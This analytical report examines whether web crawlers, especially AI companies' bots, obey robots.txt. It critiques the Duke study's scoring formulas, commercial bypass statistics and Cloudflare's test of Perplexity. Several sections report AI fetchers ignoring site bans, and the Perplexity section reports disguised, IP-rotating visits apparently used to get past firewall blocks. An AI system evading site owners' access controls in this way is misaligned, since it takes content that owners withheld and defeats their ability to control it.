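Large publishers can also use robots.txt as a bargaining tool. Liu and colleagues examined archived robots.txt files from about 40,000 consistently popular sites and found that 484 sites had removed restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith.

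Individual artists have far less control. Of the 203 artists in the survey, 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Those who know about it may still be unable to edit the file. The researchers examined 1,182 artists' websites and found that more than three quarters were on eight hosting services. Only one of these, the paid version of Wix, let users edit the file directly, and none of its artists had done so. Squarespace offered a simple switch to disallow AI crawlers, but only 17% of its artists had turned it on.

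Of the artists who had not heard of robots.txt before the survey, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it, although they had read in the question that most companies do. The researchers recruited through artists' professional networks and social media groups, and 83% of the respondents had already taken steps against AI, so the sample may be more wary than artists in general. Judging by the study's tests, the doubters were too pessimistic about most of the large training crawlers but right about ByteDance's and nearly all the third-party apps.

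## The Duke University experiment

Kim and colleagues at Duke University tested bots on an established website with real traffic, whereas Liu and colleagues had built small sites for their test. In early 2025, the Duke researchers had the site's robots.txt replaced with a stricter version every two weeks and measured how bots responded. When the file disallowed the whole site, OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot requested only robots.txt, while ByteDance's Bytespider and Apple's Applebot kept fetching pages. The researchers also concluded that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules, but the evidence for this is much weaker because they scored each rule with a different formula and the figures for AI programs partly contradict the conclusion.

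### Four files in eight weeks

The study used server logs from 36 university websites, which recorded about 3.9 million requests over 40 days in February and March 2025. To exclude human traffic, Kim and colleagues removed sessions by logged-in users and anyone on the university's Wi-Fi. They identified bots by their user-agent strings and sorted them into the categories used by Dark Visitors, the industry list that the San Diego and Chicago study also used. Two search bots, Applebot and YisouSpider, together accounted for about 30% of all the traffic. YisouSpider appears to collect pages for a Chinese search engine.

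For the experiment, the researchers chose one site that attracted many bots. Support staff installed four versions of its robots.txt, each for two weeks:

1. **Open.** The site's usual file let bots fetch everything except two error pages and a secure area.
2. **30-second delay.** The second version added the line "Crawl-delay: 30" to the usual file.
3. **One folder.** The third version allowed most bots to fetch only the pages under /page-data/, a folder that scrapers often visited.
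4. **Full disallow.** The last version disallowed the whole site for most bots.

At the university's request, eight bots kept their usual access under the last two versions. They included Googlebot, Bingbot and DuckDuckGo's DuckAssistBot. GPTBot, ClaudeBot and the other AI crawlers had no groups of their own, so the asterisk group applied to them. With seven of the eight exemptions left out, the final file looked like this:

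```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /
Disallow: /404
Disallow: /dev-404-page
Disallow: /secure/*

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

The site received between 111,000 and 119,000 visits under each version, from 75 to 87 recognised bots, so its overall traffic hardly changed. Individual bots varied more. YisouSpider's activity across the university's sites surged in mid-March, for example, and Applebot's also varied a lot. Each version ran only once, in order of strictness, so a bot that happened to finish a large crawl around the time the file changed could seem to be responding to the new version. Restoring the open file at the end would have helped to distinguish such coincidences from real responses.

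### Three formulas

Kim and colleagues gave each bot a score from 0 to 1 for each of the three restrictions:

- **30-second delay:** gaps of at least 30 seconds ÷ all gaps between successive requests
- **One folder:** (requests for robots.txt + requests under /page-data/) ÷ all requests
- **Full disallow:** requests for robots.txt ÷ all requests

A full-disallow score of 1 means the bot requested only robots.txt. Lower scores are harder to interpret because they depend on how often the bot requested that file as well as how many pages it fetched. A bot that requests robots.txt 99 times and fetches one page scores 0.99. A bot that requests it once and fetches one page scores 0.5, although both bots broke the rule once. A bot that requests the file 99 times and fetches 99 pages also scores 0.5, despite 99 violations.

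Under the delay rule, reading robots.txt can lower a bot's score. Suppose a bot fetches one page a minute and reads robots.txt one second before each page. The gaps between its requests alternate between one second and 59 seconds, so it scores about 0.5, assuming that requests for robots.txt count here as they do in the other two formulas. If it stopped reading the file, its score would rise to 1.

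The delay score is also a poor measure of the load on the server. The researchers measured gaps separately for each combination of network, internet address and user-agent string, and gave any combination with a single request a score of 1. This stops them from mistaking two unrelated visitors for one, but it favours crawlers that use many addresses. Ten machines at different addresses that each send a request every 30 seconds would together send one every three seconds, on average, and still score 1. A crawler that sent one request from each of 1,000 addresses within a minute would also score 1.

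The standard lets crawlers rely on a cached copy of robots.txt for 24 hours, so a crawler can comply and still do badly on the other two scores. A crawler might, for example, read robots.txt once a day and fetch 100 ordinary pages a day. If the one-folder version replaces the open one just after the crawler's daily check, the crawler may fetch another 100 pages before it sees the change. Even if it then obeys for the rest of the fortnight, it will have made 14 requests for robots.txt and 100 for other pages, and the formula gives it 14 ÷ 114, or 0.12.

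The researchers also left out bots that made fewer than five requests under any version of the file. This avoids scores based on one or two visits, but it may have removed some of the most compliant bots. A crawler that responded to the full disallow by checking robots.txt once a week, and fetched nothing else, would have made only two or three requests in the fortnight.

### Which bots obeyed

The category scores below are averages weighted by the number of requests each bot made. "Training crawlers" are the bots that Dark Visitors calls AI data scrapers. SEO crawlers belong to companies that help websites rank higher in search results. Headless browsers run without a visible window, usually under a script's control.

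| Category | 30-second delay | One folder | Full disallow | Requests under full disallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1,126 |
| Training crawlers | 0.560 | 0.352 | 0.771 | 1,822 |
| AI search crawlers | 0.895 | 0.673 | 0.348 | 1,056 |
| Search engine crawlers | 0.777 | 0.365 | 0.186 | 6,409 |
| SEO crawlers | 0.645 | 0.832 | 0.639 | 1,268 |
| Fetchers, such as link-preview bots | 0.927 | 0.277 | 0.377 | 235 |
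| Intelligence gatherers | 0.809 | 0.372 | 0.094 | 1,008 |
| Headless browsers | 0.036 | 0.278 | 0.011 | 1,282 |
| Other | 0.486 | 0.119 | 0.016 | 4,770 |
| All | 0.618 | 0.314 | 0.261 | 18,976 |

SEO crawlers had the highest average score across all three rules (0.704), followed by AI assistants (0.665). Kim and colleagues found the assistants' high score surprising, given press reports of AI bots ignoring robots.txt. But the "AI assistants" row covers only one bot, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, so it doesn't show how assistants generally behave.

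Individual bots' scores under the full disallow are more informative than the averages. The last column of the next table, calculated from these scores, gives the number of other requests each bot made per request for robots.txt.

| Bot | Full-disallow score | Other requests per reading of robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 1.000 | None |
| ClaudeBot | 1.000 | None |
| ChatGPT-User | 1.000 | None |
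| Applebot | 0.043 | About 22 |
| Bytespider | 0.028 | About 35 |
| Headless Chrome | 0.011 | About 90 |

The Duke study provides better evidence about GPTBot and ClaudeBot than the San Diego and Chicago study. Both bots had already obeyed robots.txt on the San Diego and Chicago test sites, but the Duke site was established and busy, and they still stayed away from its pages when the `User-agent: *` group disallowed them. Bytespider also behaved much the same in both studies.

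Headless Chrome is software that anyone can run, so its score combines the behaviour of an unknown number of people and companies rather than that of a single operator.

### Why Applebot may not have been disobedient

Applebot's 0.043 seems to contradict the earlier study, in which it obeyed. The likely reason is Apple's documented rule that Applebot follows the instructions for Googlebot if a robots.txt file doesn't name Applebot but does name Googlebot. Duke's last two files named Googlebot but not Applebot, and they let Googlebot crawl almost the whole site. The San Diego and Chicago researchers' first test site had only an asterisk group, and their second named each AI crawler, so Applebot had no Googlebot permissions to follow on either site.

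Apple's rule departs from RFC 9309, under which Applebot should have followed the asterisk group. A site owner who wrote Duke's file would reasonably expect Applebot to stay away. But Apple has published the rule, and an owner can override it by adding a group for Applebot. So the low score is better evidence that Apple interprets the file by its own rule than that it ignores the file.

Applebot's score also affects the average for its category, AI search crawlers. The averages give more weight to busy bots, and Applebot was one of the two busiest on the university's sites. Some of the category's fall from 0.673 to 0.348 may therefore come from how Apple interprets this particular file.

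### Whether bots obey stricter rules less

Kim and colleagues based their main conclusion on the bottom row of the category table, where the average falls from 0.618 for the delay to 0.314 for the single folder and 0.261 for the full disallow. Neither fall is good evidence for that conclusion, though it is a natural reading of the row.

The first fall compares the timing of requests with their destination. A bot that visits rarely can wait 30 seconds between requests without ever having seen the crawl-delay line, and the researchers note that a number of bots already met the 30-second limit under the open file. A high delay score therefore isn't evidence that a bot obeyed the line. To tell whether it did, one has to compare the score with the bot's behaviour before the line was added.

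The researchers made that comparison with a z-test, which measures whether two proportions differ by more than chance would usually produce. The standard formula is:

z = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)]

p₁ is the bot's score under the new rule, p₀ is the score its behaviour under the open file would have received, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of observations used to calculate them, and p is the proportion in both periods combined. If the bot's behaviour has not changed, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

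After the site asked for a delay, ChatGPT-User's score fell to 0.910 (z = −2.07), meaning that it kept its requests 30 seconds apart slightly less often than before. This is little evidence of defiance, since the bot fetches pages when people ask ChatGPT questions, and the gaps between its requests depend largely on when they ask. The result is also only just significant. With more than two dozen bots and three rules, chance alone would produce around four results this extreme, and probably more, because the formula assumes independent observations and web requests tend to come in bursts. The score of 0.910 can't be read as 91% compliance, because the request for a delay made no visible difference.

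The second fall, from 0.314 to 0.261, would be expected even if no bot changed its behaviour, because the two scores count different requests as compliant. The one-folder score counts requests for robots.txt and for /page-data/, while the full-disallow score counts only requests for robots.txt. A bot that ignored both versions of robots.txt and behaved the same throughout would therefore score lower under the full disallow if it ever visited the folder. For example, a bot that made 5 requests for robots.txt, 25 under /page-data/ and 70 for other pages in each fortnight would score 0.30 and then 0.05.

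Headless browsers may be an example. Their score fell from 0.278 to 0.011, but the names /page-data/ and /dev-404-page suggest that the site was built with Gatsby, a tool whose pages automatically load data files from /page-data/. If so, a headless browser that opened a disallowed page would often also have requested a file from /page-data/, which was allowed, and that request would have counted in its favor.

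Because the formula had become harsher, the scores that rose are more interesting than those that fell. Scores rose from 0.352 to 0.771 for training crawlers, from 0.131 to 1.000 for ChatGPT-User, and from 0.277 to 0.377 for link-preview bots and other fetchers. The combined score for the three AI categories, weighted by requests, is 0.78 for the delay, 0.32 for the single folder and 0.72 for the full disallow.

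The numbers of requests point the same way. Multiplying each category's requests by the share that did not comply gives a rough count of the violations:

| Category | Disallowed requests, one folder | Disallowed requests, full disallow |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants (ChatGPT-User) | 1,872 | 0 |
| Training crawlers | 1,182 | 417 |
| AI search crawlers | 319 | 689 |
| Total | 3,373 | 1,106 |

AI programs made about two thirds fewer disallowed requests under the full disallow, even though it covered more pages. AI search crawlers made more, perhaps partly because of Applebot. Demand for the site may have changed between the two fortnights, and some of the requests may have relied on cached copies, so these counts are imperfect too. They are still easier to compare than the scores, and they don't support the claim that AI programs obey strict rules less.

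A more plausible reading is that some bots obey a complete ban better than a partial one. ChatGPT-User is the clearest case. It stayed off the whole site when robots.txt disallowed everything, but made nearly 1,900 requests outside the permitted folder when the file allowed only one folder. That matches the two tests described earlier, in which it obeyed a site-wide ban in November 2024 but fetched a page from a disallowed directory in March 2025. The Duke logs date from the weeks before the March test, which makes it less likely that OpenAI had simply stopped applying robots.txt to the bot between the two tests.

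It isn't clear why a partial ban would cause trouble. The one-folder file was fairly unambiguous, since its asterisk group had one allow line and one disallow line, and a program would get the same result whether it applied the first matching line or the longest. ChatGPT-User does seem to have read the file less often relative to the pages it took. At most 282 of its 2,154 requests in that fortnight were for robots.txt, compared with all 1,126 under the full disallow. It may have checked the file before each fetch only if its last check had ended in a refusal, but the logs aren't enough to confirm this.

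The result describes ChatGPT-User in early 2025, before OpenAI withdrew its promise that the bot would follow robots.txt. Even so, when Search Engine World separately tested 12 assistants on one site, ChatGPT was one of three that did not fetch a disallowed page.

### How often bots read the file

A bot must read a new robots.txt before it can respond to it, and many bots in the Duke experiment did not. While the crawl delay was in force, 9 of 34 bots did not request the file. Under each of the two stricter versions, 15 of 47 did not request it.

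Some of these bots seemed to comply anyway, including Slackbot, from the messaging service Slack, and Googlebot-Image, which collects pictures for Google. Kim and colleagues suggest that such bots either complied by accident or had a copy of the file from somewhere else. Accident is a good explanation for compliance with the delay rule, which a bot can satisfy by visiting rarely. It could also explain compliance with the one-folder rule if the bot mainly wanted files from that folder. A shared copy is plausible for Googlebot-Image, because Google states that its crawlers may share cached copies of robots.txt. Under the full disallow, these bots can't appear to comply, because a bot that never requests the file automatically scores 0.

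Other bots, including Bytespider, read some versions of robots.txt and not others. Bytespider's score of 0.028 is above zero, so it must have requested the file at some point during the full disallow. If it did so only near the end of the fortnight, many of its earlier requests could have followed an out-of-date copy. That would fit the site owners' reports that Bytespider stops after fetching an updated file. Relying on a copy for that long still breaks with the standard, but the owner could wait for Bytespider to fetch the new file instead of blocking it.

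The researchers also examined how regularly bots returned to robots.txt on other university sites. They concluded that some categories, including AI search crawlers, rarely check it. On the test site, AI search crawlers as a group checked it more often. Their score of 0.348 on 1,056 requests means that about 367 of the requests were for robots.txt, or 26 a day. By the same calculation, training crawlers requested the file about 100 times a day and ChatGPT-User about 80 times. The two findings are compatible if a few bots made most of the robots.txt requests, or if bots check a busy site more often than a quiet one.

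These differences affect how long a site owner should wait before deciding that a bot disobeys robots.txt. One day is enough for a crawler that follows the standard. Even Duke's two weeks may have been too short for one that reads the file only occasionally, and waiting won't help with a bot that never reads it.

### Possible impostors

Exempting Googlebot and seven other bots gave other programs a reason to impersonate them, so Kim and colleagues also looked for signs of spoofing. They had replaced the internet addresses in the logs with codes to protect visitors' privacy, which made it hard to check a visitor against an operator's published list, so they used the ASN test mentioned earlier. If one network sends more than 90% of a bot's requests, the test treats requests from any other network as suspect. It flagged 18 bots.

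That number could be too high or too low. Some of the 18 may be honest bots with a second network, as AhrefsBot seems to be, while the test misses impostors that use the same cloud network as the real bot. The test also detects impersonation only when impostors are fairly rare, so it misses the worst cases. If impostors send 15% of the requests under a bot's name, the real operator's network accounts for at most 85%, so no network passes the 90% threshold and the bot isn't flagged. The same happens when an honest operator spreads its crawler over several networks.

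Even rare impersonation can distort a compliance score, because a real bot that obeys a ban nearly disappears from the logs while its impostors keep making requests. Suppose a bot normally makes 980 requests a fortnight and impostors make another 20 under its name, or 2% of the total. When the site disallows everything, the real bot only reads robots.txt once a day, making 14 requests, while the impostors still request 20 pages. The score for that name is 14 ÷ 34, or 0.41, even though the real bot obeyed perfectly.

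Impostors don't cast doubt on the scores of 1.000. An impostor that took pages under the name GPTBot or ClaudeBot would have lowered that bot's score, so almost nobody can have done this on the test site during the full disallow. Low and middling scores are less certain, because impostors may have lowered them. Before holding an operator responsible for such a score, a researcher would need to recalculate it using only requests from IP addresses that the operator has confirmed as its own.

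## What publishers' server logs show

The academic researchers tested AI crawlers on only one or two websites at a time. Companies that sell monitoring and blocking tools see the traffic of thousands of sites, and some publish how often bots break robots.txt rules. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, but Known Agents reports that bots follow the file 98.5% of the time. Both figures could be right, because a bot that ignores robots.txt breaks more rules on sites that have more of them.

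### How TollBit counts a bypass

TollBit gives publishers free software for monitoring AI bots, along with a "bot paywall", a page that asks redirected bots to pay for access. According to TollBit's *Bot Management*, the company's main business is monetisation and enforcement. A publisher that could rely on robots.txt would have less need for a paywall, so high figures for bots bypassing robots.txt help TollBit commercially. That is a reason to look closely at the method, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

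TollBit's *Analytics (Coming soon!)* explains that the company uses logs from the servers that deliver a site's pages. These logs are good raw data because they include bots that never run a page's scripts, and ordinary analytics tools miss those bots.

TollBit counts any request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the bot's operator says about robots.txt, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. A request therefore counts even if the server refuses it, and ten requests for the same disallowed page count as ten bypasses. A request that the publisher has licensed would also count if the site's robots.txt still disallows it.

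TollBit recognises the large companies' bots by their user-agent strings, so an impostor's requests count against the bot it imitates. It relies on specialist partner companies to detect disguised scrapers. The first edition of TollBit's *State of the Bots*, for the last quarter of 2024, estimated that unidentified programs and identified AI bots did almost the same amount of scraping per site. If that is right, a bypass rate for identified bots leaves out about half of the scraping.

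The sample has also changed. Search Engine Land noted that the first edition had no methodology section, and that TollBit said at the time that it helped over 500 publisher sites. By mid-2025 the company had signed up more than 2,000, according to *State of the Bots*, an account by the media trade body FIPP of a webinar it held with TollBit.

These publishers are unusually strict. In June 2025, 73% of one group of TollBit's sites disallowed GPTBot and 81% disallowed CCBot. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) found that a month later only about 21% of the 1,000 most popular websites had any rule for GPTBot. The comparison is rough because a rule that names GPTBot isn't always a ban, and a site can also ban GPTBot with a rule that covers all crawlers. But the gap is wide enough that TollBit's percentages can't represent the web as a whole.

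### From 3.3% to 30%

| Period | AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt |
|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 3.3% |
| January to March 2025 | 12.9% |
| April to June 2025 | 13.26% |
| October to December 2025 | 30% |
| January to June 2026 | About 8.6% (calculated from rounded totals) |

The figure for the second quarter of 2025 is the best known, partly because TollBit presented it as a fourfold rise since the end of 2024. Nearly all of that rise had happened by the end of March. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) for the first quarter gave the share as 12.9%, less than half a percentage point below the second-quarter figure, and counted over 26 million bypasses in March alone.

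The next large rise came in the second half of the year. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports TollBit's finding that 30% of AI bot scrapes in the fourth quarter violated explicit robots.txt rules. TollBit found that ChatGPT-User had the worst record, with 42% of its scrapes on sites that had disallowed it.

### How the share can rise when no bot changes its behaviour

TollBit calculates the bypass share by dividing bypasses by all AI bot requests, including requests to sites that allow the bots. Suppose a bot ignores robots.txt and spreads its requests evenly over 100 sites. If 5 of the sites disallow it, 5% of its requests are bypasses. If another 15 sites then disallow it too, its bypass share rises to 20%, although its behavior hasn't changed.

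Most bots probably fall somewhere between ignoring every rule and obeying every rule. Let *d* be the share of the pages bots want that robots.txt disallows, and *v* the share of those disallowed pages that they fetch anyway. If bots want every page equally often, then:

bypass share = dv ÷ (1 − d + dv)

The numerator is the number of disallowed pages that the bots fetch. The denominator is all the pages they fetch, disallowed and permitted, so it excludes pages they skip because of a rule. In the table below, the bots always ignore 16% of the bans they encounter, and only the number of bans changes.

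| Wanted pages that robots.txt disallows | Disallowed pages the bots fetch anyway | Bypass share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 16% | 13.8% |
| 73% | 16% | 30.2% |

So a rise from about 14% to 30%, much like TollBit's during 2025, could come entirely from stricter robots.txt files. For the same reason, a bypass share of 30% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the bots' target pages was off limits. If 73% were off limits, the bots ignored 16% of bans. If half were, they ignored 43%, and if 30% were, they ignored every ban.

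New rules at existing sites are a weak explanation for the first-quarter jump in TollBit's bypass share. Most of TollBit's publishers had disallowed the best-known bots before 2025. TollBit (2025) calls the changes in the second quarter "relatively modest", and the bypass share barely moved that quarter. The addition of new sites could have contributed to the first-quarter jump.

Traffic also shifted between types of bot. Digiday reported, using TollBit's data, that training crawls fell by around 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while fetches for users rose by around 33% and search indexing by around 59%. If the types that grew were the ones that broke the rules most often, the overall share of requests breaking the rules would have risen even if every type behaved as before.

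This shift can't explain the whole rise from 13.26% to 30%. Its effect would be largest if the bots that grew by 59% made all the bypasses but were only a small part of the traffic, and nearly all the other traffic shrank by 15%. The bypass share would then grow by a factor of 1.59 ÷ 0.85, or 1.87, to about 25%. The rest of the rise must come from changes within each type, from new rules or new sites, or from bots that began to ignore more rules.

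Some behaviour probably did change. Cody McCauley of TollBit told the FIPP webinar that some AI companies had changed their terms to say they would not follow robots.txt when fetching a page for a user. But the published percentages can't show how much of the rise came from such decisions.

### The lower figure for 2026

TollBit's *Monetize AI companies that scrape your website for free* lists more than 22 billion AI bot scrapes in the first half of 2026, of which more than 1.9 billion bypassed or ignored robots.txt. Allowing for rounding, that is between 8.3% and 9.1%, less than a third of the share for the previous quarter.

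The paywall may account for part of the fall. TollBit redirected more than 2.6 billion bot visits to it in those six months, and may not count those requests as bypasses. But even if all 2.6 billion were counted as bypasses, the total would be 4.5 billion out of 22 billion, or about 20%.

A change in the sample is a more plausible explanation. If the 12.9% share held in March 2025, the 26 million bypasses that month imply about 200 million AI scrapes. The average in the first half of 2026 was about 3.7 billion a month, roughly 18 times as many. AI bots scraped more over that period, but probably not 18 times more, so much of the 2026 traffic must have come from sites that joined the sample later.

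Those sites may well have fewer bans. In the second quarter of 2025, 52.5% of TollBit's US sites, 45.8% of its European sites and 13.5% of its Asia-Pacific sites disallowed GPTBot. All three figures are below the 73% that TollBit gave for its selected group, so sites outside that group must have been more permissive. Adding many more such sites would lower the bypass share even if no bot changed its behavior.

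The number of bypasses still rose, averaging about 317 million a month in the first half of 2026. That was 12 times the figure for March 2025, when the share was higher. The problem therefore looks worse by count and better by share, but neither figure measures how likely a bot is to obey a new rule.

Search Engine Journal reports that, in TollBit's European data for the same six months, about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached addresses that sites had disallowed. Taken literally, this is a share of bots, not requests, so a fetcher would count the same whether it broke the rules once or a million times. It can't be compared with the late-2025 figure of 30% of requests, so it isn't evidence that compliance improved or that European sites fare better.

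The bots in that group also had very different opportunities to break rules. Only 9% of the European sites disallowed Claude-User, which fetches pages for Anthropic's assistant, compared with 26% of those in North America. For Perplexity-User, the figures were 13% and 26%. PPC Land (2026) points out that a bot can only break a rule where a site has set one, so a low violation count for a new fetcher may only mean that few site owners have heard of it.

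### Known Agents' 98.5%

TollBit gains if robots.txt seems not to work, but Known Agents has the opposite interest because it sells a product that automatically updates a site's robots.txt as new bots appear. Known Agents, formerly called Dark Visitors, also compiled the list of crawlers that both academic studies used. Its *2025 Year In Review* found that many of the 1,000 most popular domains blocked some AI training crawlers but allowed others that did the same job, and recommended the product as the solution.

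Its 98.5% figure covers every kind of bot, and only 28% of the bot traffic is AI-related. Bingbot and Googlebot are the two busiest bots, followed by AhrefsBot and then Known Agent, apparently the company's own program, with 5.5% of the traffic. High compliance among search and marketing crawlers could therefore mask lower compliance among AI bots.

If the 98.5% is a share of visits, 1.5% of visits broke a rule. Even if AI bots made all of those visits, they would have broken rules on about 5.4% of their own visits (1.5 ÷ 28), which is lower than every TollBit figure for AI bots since the start of 2025.

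Differences in how many bans each company's sites have could explain most of the gap. In the table above, the same bots bypass robots.txt in 30.2% of their requests when 73% of the pages they target are off limits. When 10% are off limits, they bypass it in 1.7% of requests, which is a compliance rate of 98.3%, almost the same as Known Agents'. Ordinary websites have far fewer bans than TollBit's publishers. AnswerIndex found that 16.8% of popular sites with readable robots.txt files disallow GPTBot, so a crawler that ignored every file and visited those sites evenly under GPTBot's name would still appear to comply 83% of the time.

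Known Agents' 95.7% for Bytespider, which did badly in both academic studies, shows how little a high score may mean.

### Dashboards for individual sites

Two larger companies now let site owners look for violations in their own traffic. Cloudflare's *New Robots.txt tab for tracking crawler compliance* describes a tool that lists each crawler that requested a disallowed path, with its operator, the path, the rule it broke and the number of violations. The owner can then block the crawler with Cloudflare's other tools.

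Microsoft added a similar feature to Clarity, its website analytics service, on 23 June 2026. Clarity shows violations as a percentage of all bot requests to the site and how that percentage changes over time. Site owners can sort the violations by operator, bot and page. The feature works with logs from Cloudflare, Fastly or Amazon CloudFront, or through a WordPress plugin.

Clarity's percentage has the same weakness as TollBit's. It can rise because site owners disallow more pages, even if bots behave as before. Suppose a bot that ignores robots.txt makes 1,000 requests a week to a site, 50 of them for archive pages. When the owner disallows the archive, the bot's violation rate goes from zero to 5%.

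Cloudflare's plain count avoids that problem, but it rises whenever a bot becomes busier. Cloudflare's record of requests for robots.txt itself, which an owner can filter by crawler, is more useful. If a crawler keeps requesting an archive page after fetching the new file, it is ignoring the rule or misreading it. If it hasn't fetched the file since the change, it may be relying on an old copy.

An owner with either tool could also measure obedience more directly by comparing a bot's requests for the same pages before and after disallowing them. In the example above, a drop from 50 archive requests a week to zero would suggest that the bot obeyed. The number of permitted pages elsewhere on the site wouldn't affect the result.

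### ScalePost's 0.15%

ScalePost, a firm that tracks websites' visibility to AI services, monitored more than 50 publisher properties for 30 days. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that crawlers run by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made roughly 1 billion requests, and that "just 0.15%" of them were for robots.txt.

The percentage sounds negligible, but 0.15% of a billion is 1.5 million. Divided over 50 properties and 30 days, that comes to about 1,000 reads of robots.txt per property per day, or 250 for each of the four companies. (With more than 50 properties, the true average is a little lower.)

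A crawler that follows the standard needs to read a property's robots.txt file only about once a day. If the four companies ran 12 crawlers between them, and each read every property's file daily, they would make 18,000 reads in 30 days, or 0.0018% of the billion requests. The observed number is about 80 times that. Some of the excess may arise because one publisher's property can include several subdomains with their own files, and because a crawler can run on many machines that each check separately.

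The percentage is low because the crawlers fetch so many pages, about 667,000 per property per day. If a crawler doubled its page requests but checked robots.txt as often as before, its percentage would halve. The Duke researchers used the same ratio as a compliance score, but only while robots.txt disallowed the whole site, when an obedient bot would request nothing except robots.txt. On a site that allows crawlers, the ratio is almost useless for measuring whether they obey robots.txt.

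ScalePost's total doesn't prove that all four companies check robots.txt, either, because Googlebot could have made most of the 1.5 million reads while another company's crawler made none. Testing that would require a separate count for each crawler and each site.

### Where the logs and the experiments disagree

Commercial logs can reveal rare violations that a small experiment would miss. A crawler that broke the rules once in every 1,000 requests would probably commit no violations on the San Diego and Chicago researchers' test sites, but a log of a billion requests would show a million. The logs also cover valuable sites, where crawler operators might ignore rules they usually obey.

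TollBit lists crawlers from OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among those that bypassed robots.txt "at times" in the second quarter of 2025. The San Diego and Chicago researchers found that GPTBot, Meta-ExternalAgent and Amazonbot obeyed it. The two results are compatible for OpenAI and Meta, because each company also has a user-triggered fetcher that may have bypassed the file.

The requests attributed to Amazon are harder to explain, because Amazonbot is the only Amazon crawler that TollBit describes. Amazonbot may behave differently on large sites or misread complicated robots.txt files. Other bots could also have made the requests while posing as Amazonbot, which TollBit could check by comparing the requests' IP addresses with those Amazon publishes.

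Some of TollBit's own data suggest that many crawlers do obey robots.txt. Its Asia-Pacific sites received over three times as many AI requests as its US sites in that quarter, and training crawlers were especially active there. TollBit thinks one likely reason is that far fewer Asia-Pacific sites disallow GPTBot, which would explain the difference only if bans usually keep crawlers away. But European sites received 27% fewer requests than US sites despite having slightly fewer bans on GPTBot, so language, subject matter or demand must also affect the number of requests. The Duke researchers avoided most of these complications by changing the rules on a single site.

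Server logs also don't record what AI companies do with a page after fetching it. TollBit created test pages whose text changed every second and repeatedly asked assistants to read them. ChatGPT fetched a fresh copy after about 30 minutes. Claude's fetcher checked robots.txt, took the page once and never returned, and Claude was still giving users the same text when the test ended 16 days later. If the site had disallowed Claude's fetcher on the second day, the site's log would have shown no violations for the next two weeks, even though Claude was still using the page's text in its answers.

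## Cloudflare's test of Perplexity and the dispute over undeclared crawling

Server logs sorted by bot name miss crawlers that don't identify themselves. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of running such a crawler. Cloudflare's engineers had put pages on new, unlisted domains and barred Perplexity's bots from them, but Perplexity could still describe the pages in detail. Perplexity replied that it fetches pages only for users and that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. The test is strong evidence that Perplexity got around the ban, but the evidence for Cloudflare's estimate of how often this happened is much weaker. Later that year, Reddit sued Perplexity over a less direct method, in which an AI company gets a site's text through a scraping company and so never encounters the site's robots.txt.

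### The test on unlisted domains

Perplexity runs an "answer engine", which looks up web pages and writes an answer with links to its sources. It has two declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Perplexity-User fetches pages when users ask questions. Engadget's *Reddit sues Perplexity and three other companies* mentions earlier reports that Perplexity ignored robots.txt. In one, from 2024, Wired reported that Perplexity was also concealing its bot.

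Cloudflare investigated after some of its customers complained. They had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and set their firewalls to refuse both declared bots, yet Perplexity could still get at their content. Cloudflare confirmed that the firewalls were refusing the bots on the pages in question. Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, describe what the company did next:

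1. It bought several new domains, which no search engine had indexed and which it had not made discoverable to the public.
2. It disallowed all bots from the whole of each site in robots.txt, and set the firewall to refuse Perplexity's declared bots.
3. It asked Perplexity questions about the domains.

Perplexity gave detailed answers about the content of every domain. Cloudflare found that after the firewall blocked Perplexity's declared bot, a visitor that looked like an ordinary Chrome browser requested the pages. It used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list and switched between addresses and networks. When Cloudflare blocked this disguised visitor too, Perplexity used other websites instead and its answers became vaguer. That change is some of the best evidence in the post because it links the disguised visits to the details in the answers.

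Cloudflare also ran the test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt, found that it was disallowed and stopped. Cloudflare then removed the disallow rule but served a page refusing access, and ChatGPT-User stopped again. No visitor under another name followed either time, so Cloudflare's set-up doesn't produce disguised visits with every assistant. OpenAI no longer promises that ChatGPT-User will follow robots.txt, so the first result might be different today.

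The ChatGPT test separated robots.txt from the firewall, but the Perplexity test applied both at once. It therefore can't show what Perplexity would have done if robots.txt had been the only obstacle. Perplexity might have fetched the pages openly as Perplexity-User. Because the disguised crawler appeared after the firewall refused access, the test is better evidence that Perplexity evaded active blocking than that it ignored the voluntary rules in robots.txt. However, Corral and colleagues also report that Perplexity sometimes didn't request robots.txt at all.

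### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) distinguishes AI assistants from crawlers, which collect millions of pages without waiting for a user's request. Perplexity said that its assistant fetches a page only when a user's question requires it, uses the page immediately, and neither stores it nor trains on it. It compared its assistant to a human assistant and pointed out that Google's user-triggered fetchers don't prioritize robots.txt either. Perplexity argued that if companies like Cloudflare treat such tools as malicious bots, people's access to the web will depend on using tools those companies approve of.

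This argument fits the test fairly well. Cloudflare's engineers asked Perplexity about the domains, so the fetches were responses to a user's question, and "crawling" may be the wrong word for them. Even the declared traffic in Cloudflare's post used the name Perplexity-User. People disagree about whether robots.txt should apply to such fetches, and the dispute extends to browser agents, including the one over which Amazon has sued Perplexity.

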